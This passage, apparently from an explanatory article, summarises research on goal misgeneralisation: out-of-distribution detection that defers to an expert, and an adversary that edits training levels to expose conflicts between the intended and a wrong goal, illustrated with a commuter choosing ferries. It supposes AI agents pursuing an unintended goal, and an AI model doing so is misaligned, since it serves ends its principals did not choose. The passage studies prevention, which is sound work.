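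The machine can also check whether the situation is unfamiliar. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Trinh and colleagues of methods that detect unfamiliar situations and then ask an expert what to do, which incurs a penalty. Their own approach is to look for problems before deployment. When the training levels contained no conflict between the right goal and the wrong one, the adversary could still prevent misgeneralisation, provided it could edit levels to create such conflicts. In the commuter's case, the adversary could invent crowded ferries only if somebody had put boats in the simulator, and somebody would still have to say how much she would like each crossing.
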